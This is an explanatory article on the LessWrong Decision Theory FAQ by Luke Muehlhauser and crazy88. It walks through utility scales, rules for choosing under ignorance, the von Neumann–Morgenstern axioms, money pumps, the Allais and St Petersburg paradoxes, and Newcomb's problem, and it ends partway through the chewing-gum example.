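# The LessWrong Decision Theory FAQ by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88

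## What the FAQ is and the basic ideas it starts from

Decision theory is the study of choice by agents who have preferences about outcomes and are often unsure what will happen. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) is a long introduction to the subject by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88. They published it on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and rationality, as eleven questions with answers. It begins with what a decision is and ends with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle on which the leading theories of rational choice conflict.

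Muehlhauser was then Executive Director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) presented the FAQ as a way to clear up common confusions about decision theory. It credited only Muehlhauser, although the first line of the FAQ names crazy88 as co-author. GreaterWrong (2013), an alternative site for reading LessWrong posts, dates the FAQ to 28 February 2013. Muehlhauser had already posted a draft of one section, *Decision theory and “winning”* (2012), for feedback, on 16 October 2012 according to GreaterWrong (2012). The text now online is dated 27 March 2013, when it was last updated.

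In the comments on that draft, crazy88 described the FAQ as an introduction "rather than a substantial original contribution". crazy88 hoped that people studying decision theory in academia would find it useful, so it had to represent standard positions accurately. crazy88 acknowledged that the rest of the FAQ mostly presumed that decision theory aims to find a theory that "wins", meaning one whose followers end up better off, and wanted a section explaining how academic decision theorists see the matter. This assumption hardly affects the early questions.

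The first seven of those questions cover the vocabulary and the rules for choosing without probabilities. The eighth explains expected utility and the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that supports it. The ninth is about whether such theorems can guide action, and the tenth is about probability. The eleventh, on Newcomb's problem and rival decision algorithms, is the longest. Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge that they drew heavily on two textbooks, Michael Resnik's *Choices* (1987) and Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009). They rely more on Peterson in the early questions, where they often quote him at length and use his examples to explain the ideas.

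The LessWrong Decision Theory FAQ covers only normative decision theory, which asks what an ideally rational agent with unlimited computing power would choose. Descriptive theory studies what people do choose, and prescriptive theory studies how they might choose better. The sunk cost fallacy illustrates the difference. An ideal agent ignores money or effort already spent, but real people let it sway them, and Larrick and colleagues (1990) found that basic training in microeconomics makes the mistake less likely. The FAQ refers readers elsewhere for descriptive and prescriptive theory. It also leaves out game theory, which covers several agents whose choices affect one another, and social choice theory, which covers ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

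The authors asked readers to report mistakes. One reader noticed that an option in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, offered a 34% chance of $27,000 when the prize should have been $24,000. The error removed the paradox, because the other option was a 33% chance of $27,000, and nobody had a reason to prefer the same prize at worse odds. The same reader pointed out that a passage from Resnik on the prisoner's dilemma gave a twenty-five-year sentence while the table beneath it gave twenty years. A typical reply was "Fixed for the next update", and the current text has both figures right. Another error remains, although a reader reported it: the term "minimax" appears once where the authors mean "maximin".

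### Right decisions and rational ones

The FAQ distinguishes a rational decision from one that turns out well. It counts a decision as rational if the agent does what she has most reason to do at the time of choosing. In Peterson's account of a battle in 1700, King Carl of Sweden and 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large. The attack was almost certain to fail, but an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians and the Swedes won. Peterson calls the decision to attack right because it turned out well, but irrational because the Swedes had no good reason to expect a win.

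One commenter called this "obvious hogwash" and stopped reading, because he thought a lucky outcome cannot redeem a stupid decision. Other readers replied that the passage agrees with him. Luck can make a decision right in Peterson's sense but doesn't affect whether it was rational. Decision theory is about rational decisions, since nobody can know in advance which decision will be right.

### States, acts and outcomes

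To apply any rule, an agent first has to set the problem out. Suppose fire insurance costs $100 on a house worth $100,000. The possible conditions of the world (fire or no fire) are the states, the things the owner can do are the acts, and each act combined with a state gives an outcome. A decision matrix lays them out:

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | House gone, $99,900 in hand | House kept, $100 spent |
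| Do not insure | House gone, nothing in hand | House kept, nothing spent |

Formally, an act is a function that takes a state and returns an outcome. The acts must be particular ones ("sailing west in 1492", not "sailing"), and the agent must choose exactly one of them. The matrix needs columns only for states that could affect the agent's preference among the acts. Muehlhauser and crazy88 also draw the insurance problem as a tree, with a square where the owner chooses and circles where chance determines what happens next. A tree suits a series of decisions better than a matrix does. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

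The matrix also shows that the definition of a right decision is loose. The FAQ calls a decision right if and only if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome. An owner who insures and then has a fire ends up with $99,900 and no house. That is worse than still having the house, so by this definition insuring was not right, even though it was clearly the better act given the fire. It makes sense to compare only the outcomes in the matrix column for the state that occurred.

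An insured owner has $99,900 worth of house and cash whether or not the house burns, while an uninsured owner has $100,000 if it doesn't burn and nothing if it does. In money alone, the insurance is worth buying on average only if the chance of fire is above one in a thousand. Many people would reasonably buy it at lower odds, because losing everything would hurt them far more than a thousand times as much as losing $100.

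### Utility and its scales

Decision theorists measure preferences in utility rather than dollars. The FAQ's example is a choice between a sure $1 million and a 50% chance of $3 million, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected monetary value, 0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million, yet many people would take the sure million. For somebody with no money, going from nothing to $1 million may matter much more than going from $1 million to $3 million. If her utilities for $0, $1 million and $3 million are 0, 1,000 and 1,500, the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble has 0.5 × 1,500 = 750, so the sure million is the better choice given her preferences.

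Utility here is only a record of preference. It is not happiness, and it is not the "total utility" that utilitarian philosophers want to increase. How much the numbers mean depends on the scale:

- On an ordinal scale only the order counts. An outcome at 12 is better than one at 6, and nothing follows about how much better.
- On an interval scale the gaps count too, so the step from 0 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 12. The zero point is arbitrary, which is why 12 is not "twice as good" as 6.
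- On a ratio scale 12 is exactly twice as valuable as 6.

Expected utility needs at least an interval scale. In the million-dollar example, changing the utilities from 0, 1,000 and 1,500 to 0, 1,000 and 5,000 keeps their order but raises the gamble's expected utility to 2,500, above the sure million's 1,000. An ordinal scale therefore cannot settle the choice. An interval scale permits doubling the original numbers and adding 100 to each, which gives 2,100 for the sure million and 1,600 for the gamble, so the sure million is still the better choice.

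A reader objected to part of this, arguing that the ratio between two arbitrary differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no meaning. The reader conceded after crazy88 replied with a short algebraic argument. If every utility *u* is rescaled to *Lu* + *k*, with *L* positive, the *k*s in the ratio (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *d*) cancel by subtraction and the *L*s by division, so the ratio is unchanged.

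### Choosing without probabilities

The FAQ uses "uncertainty" in nearly the opposite sense to standard textbooks, including Peterson's, which it draws on. Peterson uses "risk" when the agent knows the probabilities and "ignorance" when they are unknown or do not exist. He notes that "uncertainty" is used either as a synonym for ignorance or as a term covering both risk and ignorance. In the FAQ, a decision under uncertainty is one where every outcome has a probability, and a decision under ignorance is one where some outcomes have none.

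The FAQ illustrates ignorance with Jane, who is ordering at a restaurant she knows nothing about. Monkfish is superb from a good chef and terrible from a bad one, and she cannot assign a probability to the chef being good or bad.

| | The chef is good | The chef is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Order the hamburger | A decent meal | A decent meal |
| Order the monkfish | A superb meal | A terrible meal |
| Order nothing | Hunger | Hunger |

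One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some (weak dominance), or better in every state (strong dominance). Eating the hamburger dominates going hungry, for example, because it is better whoever is cooking. The dominance principle requires no probabilities, but it applies only when the states don't depend on the act. Suppose someone is deciding whether to steal a coat. They would be better off with the coat than without it, whether the police charge and jail them or leave them free. Theft therefore dominates honesty, but this is absurd advice because stealing the coat makes the charge likely. Newcomb's problem raises the question of exactly what sort of dependence invalidates a dominance argument.

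Jane's lunch also set off a long argument in the comments. The philosopher David Pearce held that she was irrational to order the hamburger at all, because she had discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. Others answered that rationality in this sense means getting what one wants, and doesn't determine what one should want. The FAQ uses the word the same way. Normative theory takes the agent's preferences as given, so Pearce's objection, whatever its merit as ethics, doesn't address rationality in the FAQ's sense.

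Dominance rules out going hungry but can't decide between the hamburger and the monkfish, since neither beats the other in both columns. Maximin chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst hamburger is better than the worst monkfish, so Jane orders the hamburger. When worst outcomes tie, a refinement called leximin compares the second worst, and so on. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think such caution can be plainly irrational. In their example, one act pays $1 or $10,001.01 depending on the state, and another pays $1.01 either way. Leximin favours the second act, giving up a chance at an extra $10,000 to protect one cent. A reader observed that the example has no tie in it, so it is just as much an objection to maximin. Adding a third state in which both acts pay nothing would create the tie, and leximin would still favour the second act.

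Maximax makes the opposite choice and looks only at the best outcomes. The optimism-pessimism rule mixes the two. The agent picks a degree of optimism α between 0 and 1 and scores each act as α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome). At α = 0 this is maximin and at α = 1 it is maximax. Peterson's example has two acts and six states:

| State | Value of a1 | Value of a2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 55 | 50 |
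| s2 | 18 | 87 |
| s3 | 28 | 55 |
| s4 | 10 | 90 |
| s5 | 36 | 75 |
| s6 | 100 | 70 |

With α = 0.85, a1 scores 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 10 = 86.5 and a2 scores 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84, so a1 wins. But this result depends on a high degree of optimism. In general, a1 scores 10 + 90α and a2 scores 50 + 40α, so they tie at 82 when α = 0.8, and a2 wins at any lower α. At α = 0.5, a1 scores 55 and a2 scores 70. a1's win at α = 0.85 looks even odder given the rest of the table, because a2 is better in four of the six states and its plain average is about 71, compared with 41 for a1.

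The FAQ illustrates this weakness with a smaller example. Suppose a1 yields 1, 2 or 100 and a2 yields 1, 99 or 100 across the same three states. Their best and worst outcomes are identical, so the optimism-pessimism rule ranks the acts as equal at every degree of optimism, although a2 is obviously the better choice. The rule therefore fails to respect weak dominance, a principle that hardly anyone disputes. It also requires an interval scale, which maximin and maximax do not, because it averages the best and worst outcomes.

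Their general complaint is that all these rules throw away information the agent already has. An agent short of time or computing power might have a good reason to do that, but it is hard to see why an ideal agent would, and normative theory is about ideal agents. The complaint seems right about the outcomes in the middle of the table. But using those outcomes requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and the obvious candidates for the weights are probabilities.

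### Equal odds for unknown states

Decision theorists largely agree that an agent with a probability for every outcome should maximize expected utility, so a way to assign probabilities when none are known would be very useful. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, hold that an agent always has some prior probability for every event, so decisions under ignorance never arise. Many others rely on the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns states equal probabilities if there is no reason at all to think one more probable than another.

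Peterson's objection, which the FAQ quotes, concerns a traveller who knows nothing about the weather at her destination and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the states are rain and no rain, each gets a probability of 1/2. If they are heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain, each gets 1/3, so the chance of rain rises to 2/3 though she has learned nothing. This can change her decision. Suppose carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 6 and getting soaked lowers it by 10. Her expected loss from going without the umbrella is 5 with the first list of states, so she leaves it at home, and about 6.7 with the second, so she takes it.

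Defenders reply that the principle applies only to symmetric states, such as the faces of a die that nobody has reason to think biased. Peterson answers that many events have no such symmetry. For example, one could list two states for Ann's feelings about her future husband (in love or not) or three (deeply in love, a little in love or not at all), and neither list is more natural. A reader suggested adding the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived priors from the transformations that leave a problem unchanged, and remarked that using a prior built on symmetry already asserts information about the world. The FAQ's answer on ignorance does not cover Jaynes's method and leaves the dispute over priors open. This gap is a problem because expected utility, the FAQ's focus from the eighth question on, needs a probability for every outcome.

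## Expected utility and the axioms behind it

It isn't obvious why an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities and add up the results, rather than combine them in some other way. Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss two justifications for maximizing expected utility.

One argument for maximizing expected utility appeals to the law of large numbers. Someone who faces the same decision repeatedly and always maximizes expected utility will almost certainly end up better off than someone who follows any other rule. Muehlhauser and crazy88 find this argument inadequate because nobody faces the same decision infinitely often and because a gambler with limited funds can go broke first. They illustrate the second problem with two players who bet $1 at a time on a fair coin. The example is weak because the bet has an expected gain of zero, so the rule gives no reason to play.

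Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a better example. An investor repeatedly stakes all her money on startups that have a 20% chance of paying back tenfold and otherwise pay nothing. Each investment doubles her money on average, yet after ten rounds she is bankrupt with a probability above 0.9999998. Schwarz finds the long-run argument more plausible for modest stakes. Averages then settle quickly even if the decisions differ, as long as they are independent and none is too extreme.

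### The four axioms and the theorem

The other justification works even for a single choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) considered an agent who chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. They imposed four conditions on her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states these conditions as follows, where A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A.

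- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- **Continuity:** if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability *p* at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- **Independence:** if A ≼ B, then for any C and any *p*, she finds "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C".

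The FAQ states transitivity only for strict preference. The full axiom also rules out preferring A to C while being indifferent between A and B and between B and C. No assignment of numbers could represent that pattern.

The continuity axiom sounds the most alarming because it requires the agent to accept some chance of death for a modest gain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

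Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The only other utility functions that fit her preferences are positive linear transformations of that one, so her utility is measured on an interval scale.

Lotteries make it possible to measure these utilities. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility must be 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok's must be 4.

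The theorem is mathematical and doesn't establish whether anyone ought to obey the axioms. To conclude that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, Muehlhauser and crazy88 also need the premise that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms is irrational. They state this premise separately and acknowledge that it needs its own defence.

An earlier draft called the objects of the agent's preferences "acts". A reader objected that many lotteries don't correspond to anything a person could do, and that acts, unlike lotteries, don't come with known probabilities. crazy88 answered that Peterson's textbook uses "risky acts" in the same way, but the reader found the usage confusing, particularly since the FAQ had already defined an act as a function from states to outcomes. crazy88 then rewrote the passage to explain at the outset that the options are lotteries rather than acts, and that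 each act in a decision under uncertainty corresponds to some lottery. The rewrite is an improvement, because the theorem requires preferences over far more lotteries than any agent will ever be offered.

### Whether the theory can guide a choice

That requirement leads to an objection. The VNM theorem starts from the agent's preferences between lotteries, but an agent who can state those preferences already knows which lottery to choose. An option has high expected utility because she prefers it, so its expected utility can't be her reason for preferring it.

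The FAQ quotes Peterson's example of a forty-year-old woman who wonders whether to divorce her husband. Under the theory, she must state her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and check that they are consistent. If they are, she may do whatever she likes. Peterson calls this the indirect approach. A direct approach would derive a preference about the divorce from her probabilities and her utilities for outcomes. Muehlhauser and crazy88 thought only a direct approach could guide action, but they considered the existing versions too recent to judge.

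The objection is correct about the theorem but seems to overstate the practical problem. The traveller needed only one simple comparison to fix her utility for Bangkok. If she accepts the axioms, a few such comparisons will settle her choice between complicated lotteries she has never considered. The theory is also useful to people who never calculate anything. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, rather than as a procedure to follow.

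### What Savage added, and what Ramsey did first

The VNM theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, as they are in roulette. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to supply her own probabilities, since even good weather records don't determine the odds for a particular day. Leonard Savage addressed such choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The FAQ lists Savage's system as an alternative to VNM without stating its axioms.

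Savage's agent has preferences between acts, which assign outcomes to states without giving them probabilities. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function that represent her as maximizing expected utility. The best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever a certain event occurs, her preference between them must not depend on what those outcomes are. For example, if two picnic plans both end in the same café when it rains, replacing the café with a museum in both plans should not change which plan she prefers.

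The FAQ quotes a long passage from Peterson that sketches how preferences can reveal probabilities. In one example, Caroline would rather win a sports car if her coin lands heads than if it doesn't, so she must think heads is more likely than not. If $1,000 is the most she would pay for a gamble that returns $20,000 when her car is stolen, her probability of theft is 1,000/20,000 = 0.05. That calculation assumes that she values every dollar equally, but Savage's axioms remove the need for this assumption.

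But they require the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These include acts that nobody could choose to perform, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Peterson objects instead that someone with no preferences at all could still have beliefs.

The FAQ also argues that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. For example, someone might be 55% confident that an Indian athlete will win gold at the next Olympics and 52% confident that none will. She should be willing to pay $0.55 for a bet that returns $1 if the first prediction is right, and $0.52 for a bet that returns $1 if the second is. If she buys both, she spends $1.07 and gets back exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

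Muehlhauser and crazy88 also claim that the first axiomatization of decision theory appeared in the 1947 edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. But Frank Ramsey had already proposed axioms in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published in 1931, after his death. Richard Bradley explains the method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Ramsey looks for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely to be true as false. She shows that she considers both equally likely by being indifferent between winning the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and winning that prize if the proposition is false. Ramsey uses this even gamble to measure her utilities, then uses the utilities to measure her other degrees of belief.

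According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey's axioms yield roughly the same result as Savage's, although Ramsey gave no full proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were therefore arguably the first to work out a theorem, but Ramsey had proposed axioms before them.

### Money pumps for transitivity and completeness

The FAQ's main reason for accepting the axioms is the pragmatic one that an agent who violates them can end up worse off by her own standards. For transitivity, the FAQ quotes Peterson's version of the money pump. A reader prefers novel x to y, y to z, and z to x. She has z, so she swaps it for y and then y for x. She will now pay a cent to swap x for z, which leaves her where she started with one cent less. After a billion rounds she has lost ten million dollars.

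As it stands, the argument works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. In Schwarz's example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C and knows she will be offered three swaps for a penny each: C for B, B for A, and A for C. She can see that if she accepted A, she would then swap it for C and end up where she started with less money, so she stops at B. She has paid one penny for something she prefers to C, which is not a loss.

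A different sequence does trap her. She can take A minus a penny, or go on. If she goes on, she can take B, or go on again to a final choice between A and C. She knows she would choose C at the end, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B at the second step. Going on at the first step would therefore get her B. She prefers A minus a penny, so she takes that, even though she could have had A without losing the penny by going on twice and then choosing A.

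This repaired argument is strong but hasn't ended the dispute. The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. Larry Temkin and other philosophers see no reason for such preferences to be transitive. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option can't depend on what the buyer compares it with.

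Completeness is harder to defend. Someone may have no preference between becoming a judge and becoming a pianist, and still have none when the judge's salary rises by $100. If she had been indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her prefer to be a judge. She therefore has a gap in her preferences, which completeness doesn't allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people think rationality doesn't require completeness, although most decision theorists think it should at least be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other conditions.

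In a money pump argument for completeness, an agent owns A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, which is A with $100 removed. She might swap A for B and then B for A−, losing $100. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that this works only if it is rational to swap goods one cannot compare. They add that even an agent who does swap them can avoid the pump by letting her choices depend on her earlier ones, as Michael Mandler showed in 2005. For example, she could refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so after giving up A she would keep B when offered A−. This rule never makes her act against a preference, because she has none between B and A−.

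This concession undermines much of the pragmatic case for expected utility, since no utility function can represent an agent with gaps in her preferences. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by her own standards than other available ones. They infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximizers. The FAQ refers readers to Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), which makes a related argument that anyone who steers the future in a consistent direction must maximize expected utility.

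None of the theorems usually cited shows that violating the axioms leads to losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems connect axioms with utility functions, and neither is about losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The case therefore depends on money pumps, which require extra assumptions, such as that the agent ignores options she has already turned down. Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for all four axioms, but those for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness.

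Whether an agent who follows Mandler's advice treats B as better than A− depends on her history. She does so after giving up A, but if she had started with B and never been offered A, the same rule would let her swap B for A−. This weakens a defender's possible reply that she ends up behaving as if her preferences were complete. The pragmatic argument for completeness looks weak, and so do the arguments that rely on it.

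### Independence and the Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence. In the version the FAQ uses, an agent faces two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

Many people choose A in the first case and B in the second, but no utility function is consistent with both choices. If $0 has utility 0, preferring 1A means that *U*($24,000) is greater than 33/34 × *U*($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × *U*($24,000) > 0.33 × *U*($27,000), which means preferring 2A. Choice 2 is in effect a 34% chance of facing choice 1, so independence requires choosing the same option in both cases.

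Savage held that people who choose 1A and 2B are making a mistake and should change their preferences. Peterson replies, in a passage the FAQ quotes, that many people who have thought hard about the case still consider those choices rational. The FAQ leans towards Savage, treating the paradox as clear evidence of how people choose but doubtful evidence of how they should. Mongin (2019), who reconstructed the debate at a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, argues that Allais meant the paradox normatively, although he was concerned less with whether particular choices were rational than with whether the person making them was. Decision theorists generally came to treat it as an empirical refutation only from the late 1970s.

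One way to save expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Schwarz notes that someone who gives up a sure prize and wins nothing also feels frustrated, more so than if she had lost a long shot. If the frustration is part of the outcome, the two ways of getting nothing can have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. This seems right for people who dislike frustration. But if a theorist may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference violates independence, the axiom no longer rules out any preferences.

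The philosopher Lara Buchak instead defends a rule that permits aversion to risk itself. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the chance. Schwarz's version of the paradox shows the effect, if utility equals money. A sure £1,000 scores 1,000. A gamble with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200, or about 987, so she takes the sure £1,000. But a 20% chance of £1,000 scores 40 and a 19% chance of £1,200 scores about 43, so she takes the 19% chance. With the FAQ's numbers, the Allais pattern would require a differently shaped function, because 0.33/0.34 equals 33/34 and the two choices would still match under squaring.

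The FAQ's answer on ignorance overstates the consensus when it reports "near-universal agreement" that agents who have probabilities should maximize expected utility. Expected utility is the orthodox theory, but Allais and Buchak reject it as a general standard of rationality, and Schwarz sees nothing incoherent in wanting a predictable outcome.

In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on yellow than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or blue" than on "yellow or blue". The first preference implies that the probability of blue is above 1/3, and the second implies that it is below 1/3. For this reason, the LessWrong post *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* calls this pattern a violation of subjective probability, whereas it calls the Allais pattern a violation of expected utility.

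### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St Petersburg paradox in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tosses. The FAQ measures the prize in units of utility. Each possible value of *n* adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the player should pay any finite price to play, but few people would pay much.

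An earlier version of the FAQ described limiting utilities to finite values as ad hoc. A reader pointed out that the VNM theorem already assigns a real number to every lottery, and infinity isn't a real number. The authors added this reply to the text, but it rules out only infinite utilities. As the LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains, a VNM agent's utilities can still rise without limit even though each one is finite. The theorem in its standard form covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, so the trouble begins when someone extends the expected utility rule to games with infinitely many, such as the St Petersburg game.

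Muehlhauser and crazy88 then try to show that the problem survives a cap on utility. They take a game from page 85 of Peterson's textbook that pays 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ units of utility or L, whichever is smaller. Even if L is extremely low, they write, paying that amount to play seems unreasonable. They add Peterson's remark that about nine players in ten will win no more than 8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. (The exact figure is 7/8.)

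Paying L would be unreasonable, but expected utility theory implies this too, so the example as printed is no objection to the theory. The prize is never more than L and is often less, so for any L above 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the expected utility is below L. If L = 1, the prize stays under the cap for the first 332 values of *n*, each of which adds 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the expected utility. The remaining values together add about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for a total of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹⁸. An expected utility maximizer would therefore refuse to pay 1, or even a billionth of 1.

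A reader had raised a different objection to the passage, asking what "extremely low" could mean next to numbers like 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The reader suggested that people who object at L = 1 might not object at L = 10⁻⁹⁹. Under the theory, that price is still too high, because the game is then worth only 4.25 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, less than half of L.

The objection works only if L is enormous and the price is much smaller than L. Each doubling of L adds only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the expected utility, so the game is worth 1 only after L has doubled about 10¹⁰⁰ times and has roughly 3 × 10⁹⁹ digits. The theory does then recommend paying 1 for a game that nearly always returns almost nothing.

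*Tiny probabilities of great value*, on utilitarianism.net, gives a simpler example of the same point. Someone repeatedly accepts a 0.1% relative reduction in their chance of getting a happy life in return for making that life ten times as long. If utility is proportional to years of happy life, every trade raises expected utility. After about 50,000 trades, the chance of success is below one in 10²¹, although stopping early would have given a more than 99% chance of ten billion happy years.

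## Newcomb's problem and the dispute between causal and evidential theory

Newcomb's problem divides philosophers over which probabilities an agent should use to calculate expected utility. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Muehlhauser and crazy88's version, a superintelligent machine called Omega offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B.

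Omega has already predicted the choice, filled the boxes and left. It put $1 million in box B if it predicted the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both. The player has watched Omega play a thousand games with similar people and predict correctly every time.

| | Omega predicted "only B" | Omega predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
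| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes ("two-boxing") is that the money is already in box B or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so two-boxing dominates. The argument for taking only box B ("one-boxing") is that everyone who did so left with $1 million and everyone who took both left with $1,000. The player can be almost certain of getting the same result as others who made the same choice. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was. Many thought the other side was "just being silly".

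### One formula, two kinds of probability

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) share a formula. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ Pr_A(O) × V(A & O),

where V(A & O) is the value of doing A with outcome O, and Pr_A(O) is the probability of O on the supposition that the agent does A. The theories differ only over Pr_A(O). In EDT it is the conditional probability Pr(O | A), which measures how likely O is given the news that the agent does A. In CDT it is the probability that O would follow if the agent were to do A.

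Causal and evidential theory usually agree, but they differ when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but doesn't influence it. Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal reading of the formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978.

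Suppose that each dollar is worth one unit of utility and that Omega never errs. For an EDT agent, one-boxing makes it certain that box B is full and two-boxing makes it certain that it is empty, so one-boxing scores 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores 1,000. A CDT agent uses the same probability for both acts, since neither affects what is in the box. If she thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty, the scores are:

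- One-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- Two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The even odds are arbitrary. Whatever probability she gives to box B being full, two-boxing comes out exactly 1,000 ahead.

The theories conflict even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If it predicts each choice with accuracy *q*, an EDT agent values one-boxing at 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing at 1,000*q* + 1,001,000(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*. The agent therefore prefers one-boxing whenever *q* is above 0.5005. At 51% accuracy, for example, one-boxing is worth 510,000 and two-boxing is worth 491,000.

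The dispute is also about when dominance reasoning is sound. Both sides reject it in the coat thief example, because stealing the coat makes a criminal charge more likely. Causal theorists think dominance reasoning fails only when the act influences the states, while evidential theorists think it fails whenever the act changes how probable the states are.

### Chewing gum and the tickle defence

So far EDT seems to have the advantage, since its followers end up rich. Its critics reply with cases in which an act is a symptom of something bad but does no harm itself. Muehlhauser and crazy88 use one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The gum itself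 is protective:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

These figures can't all describe the same population. The death rate among all chewers is a weighted average of 89% and 8%, so it can't be 90%. The death rate among people who don't chew must be at least 11%, so it can't be 10%.

We can repair the example by supposing that 90% of chewers have the gene and only 10% of non-chewers do. The death rate is then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% among chewers and 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% among non-chewers. An EDT agent who goes by these overall rates will avoid gum, because chewing would be strong evidence that she has the gene. A CDT agent will chew, because her choice can't change her genes and gum lowers her risk by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't. Nearly everyone agrees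 that chewing is the right choice.

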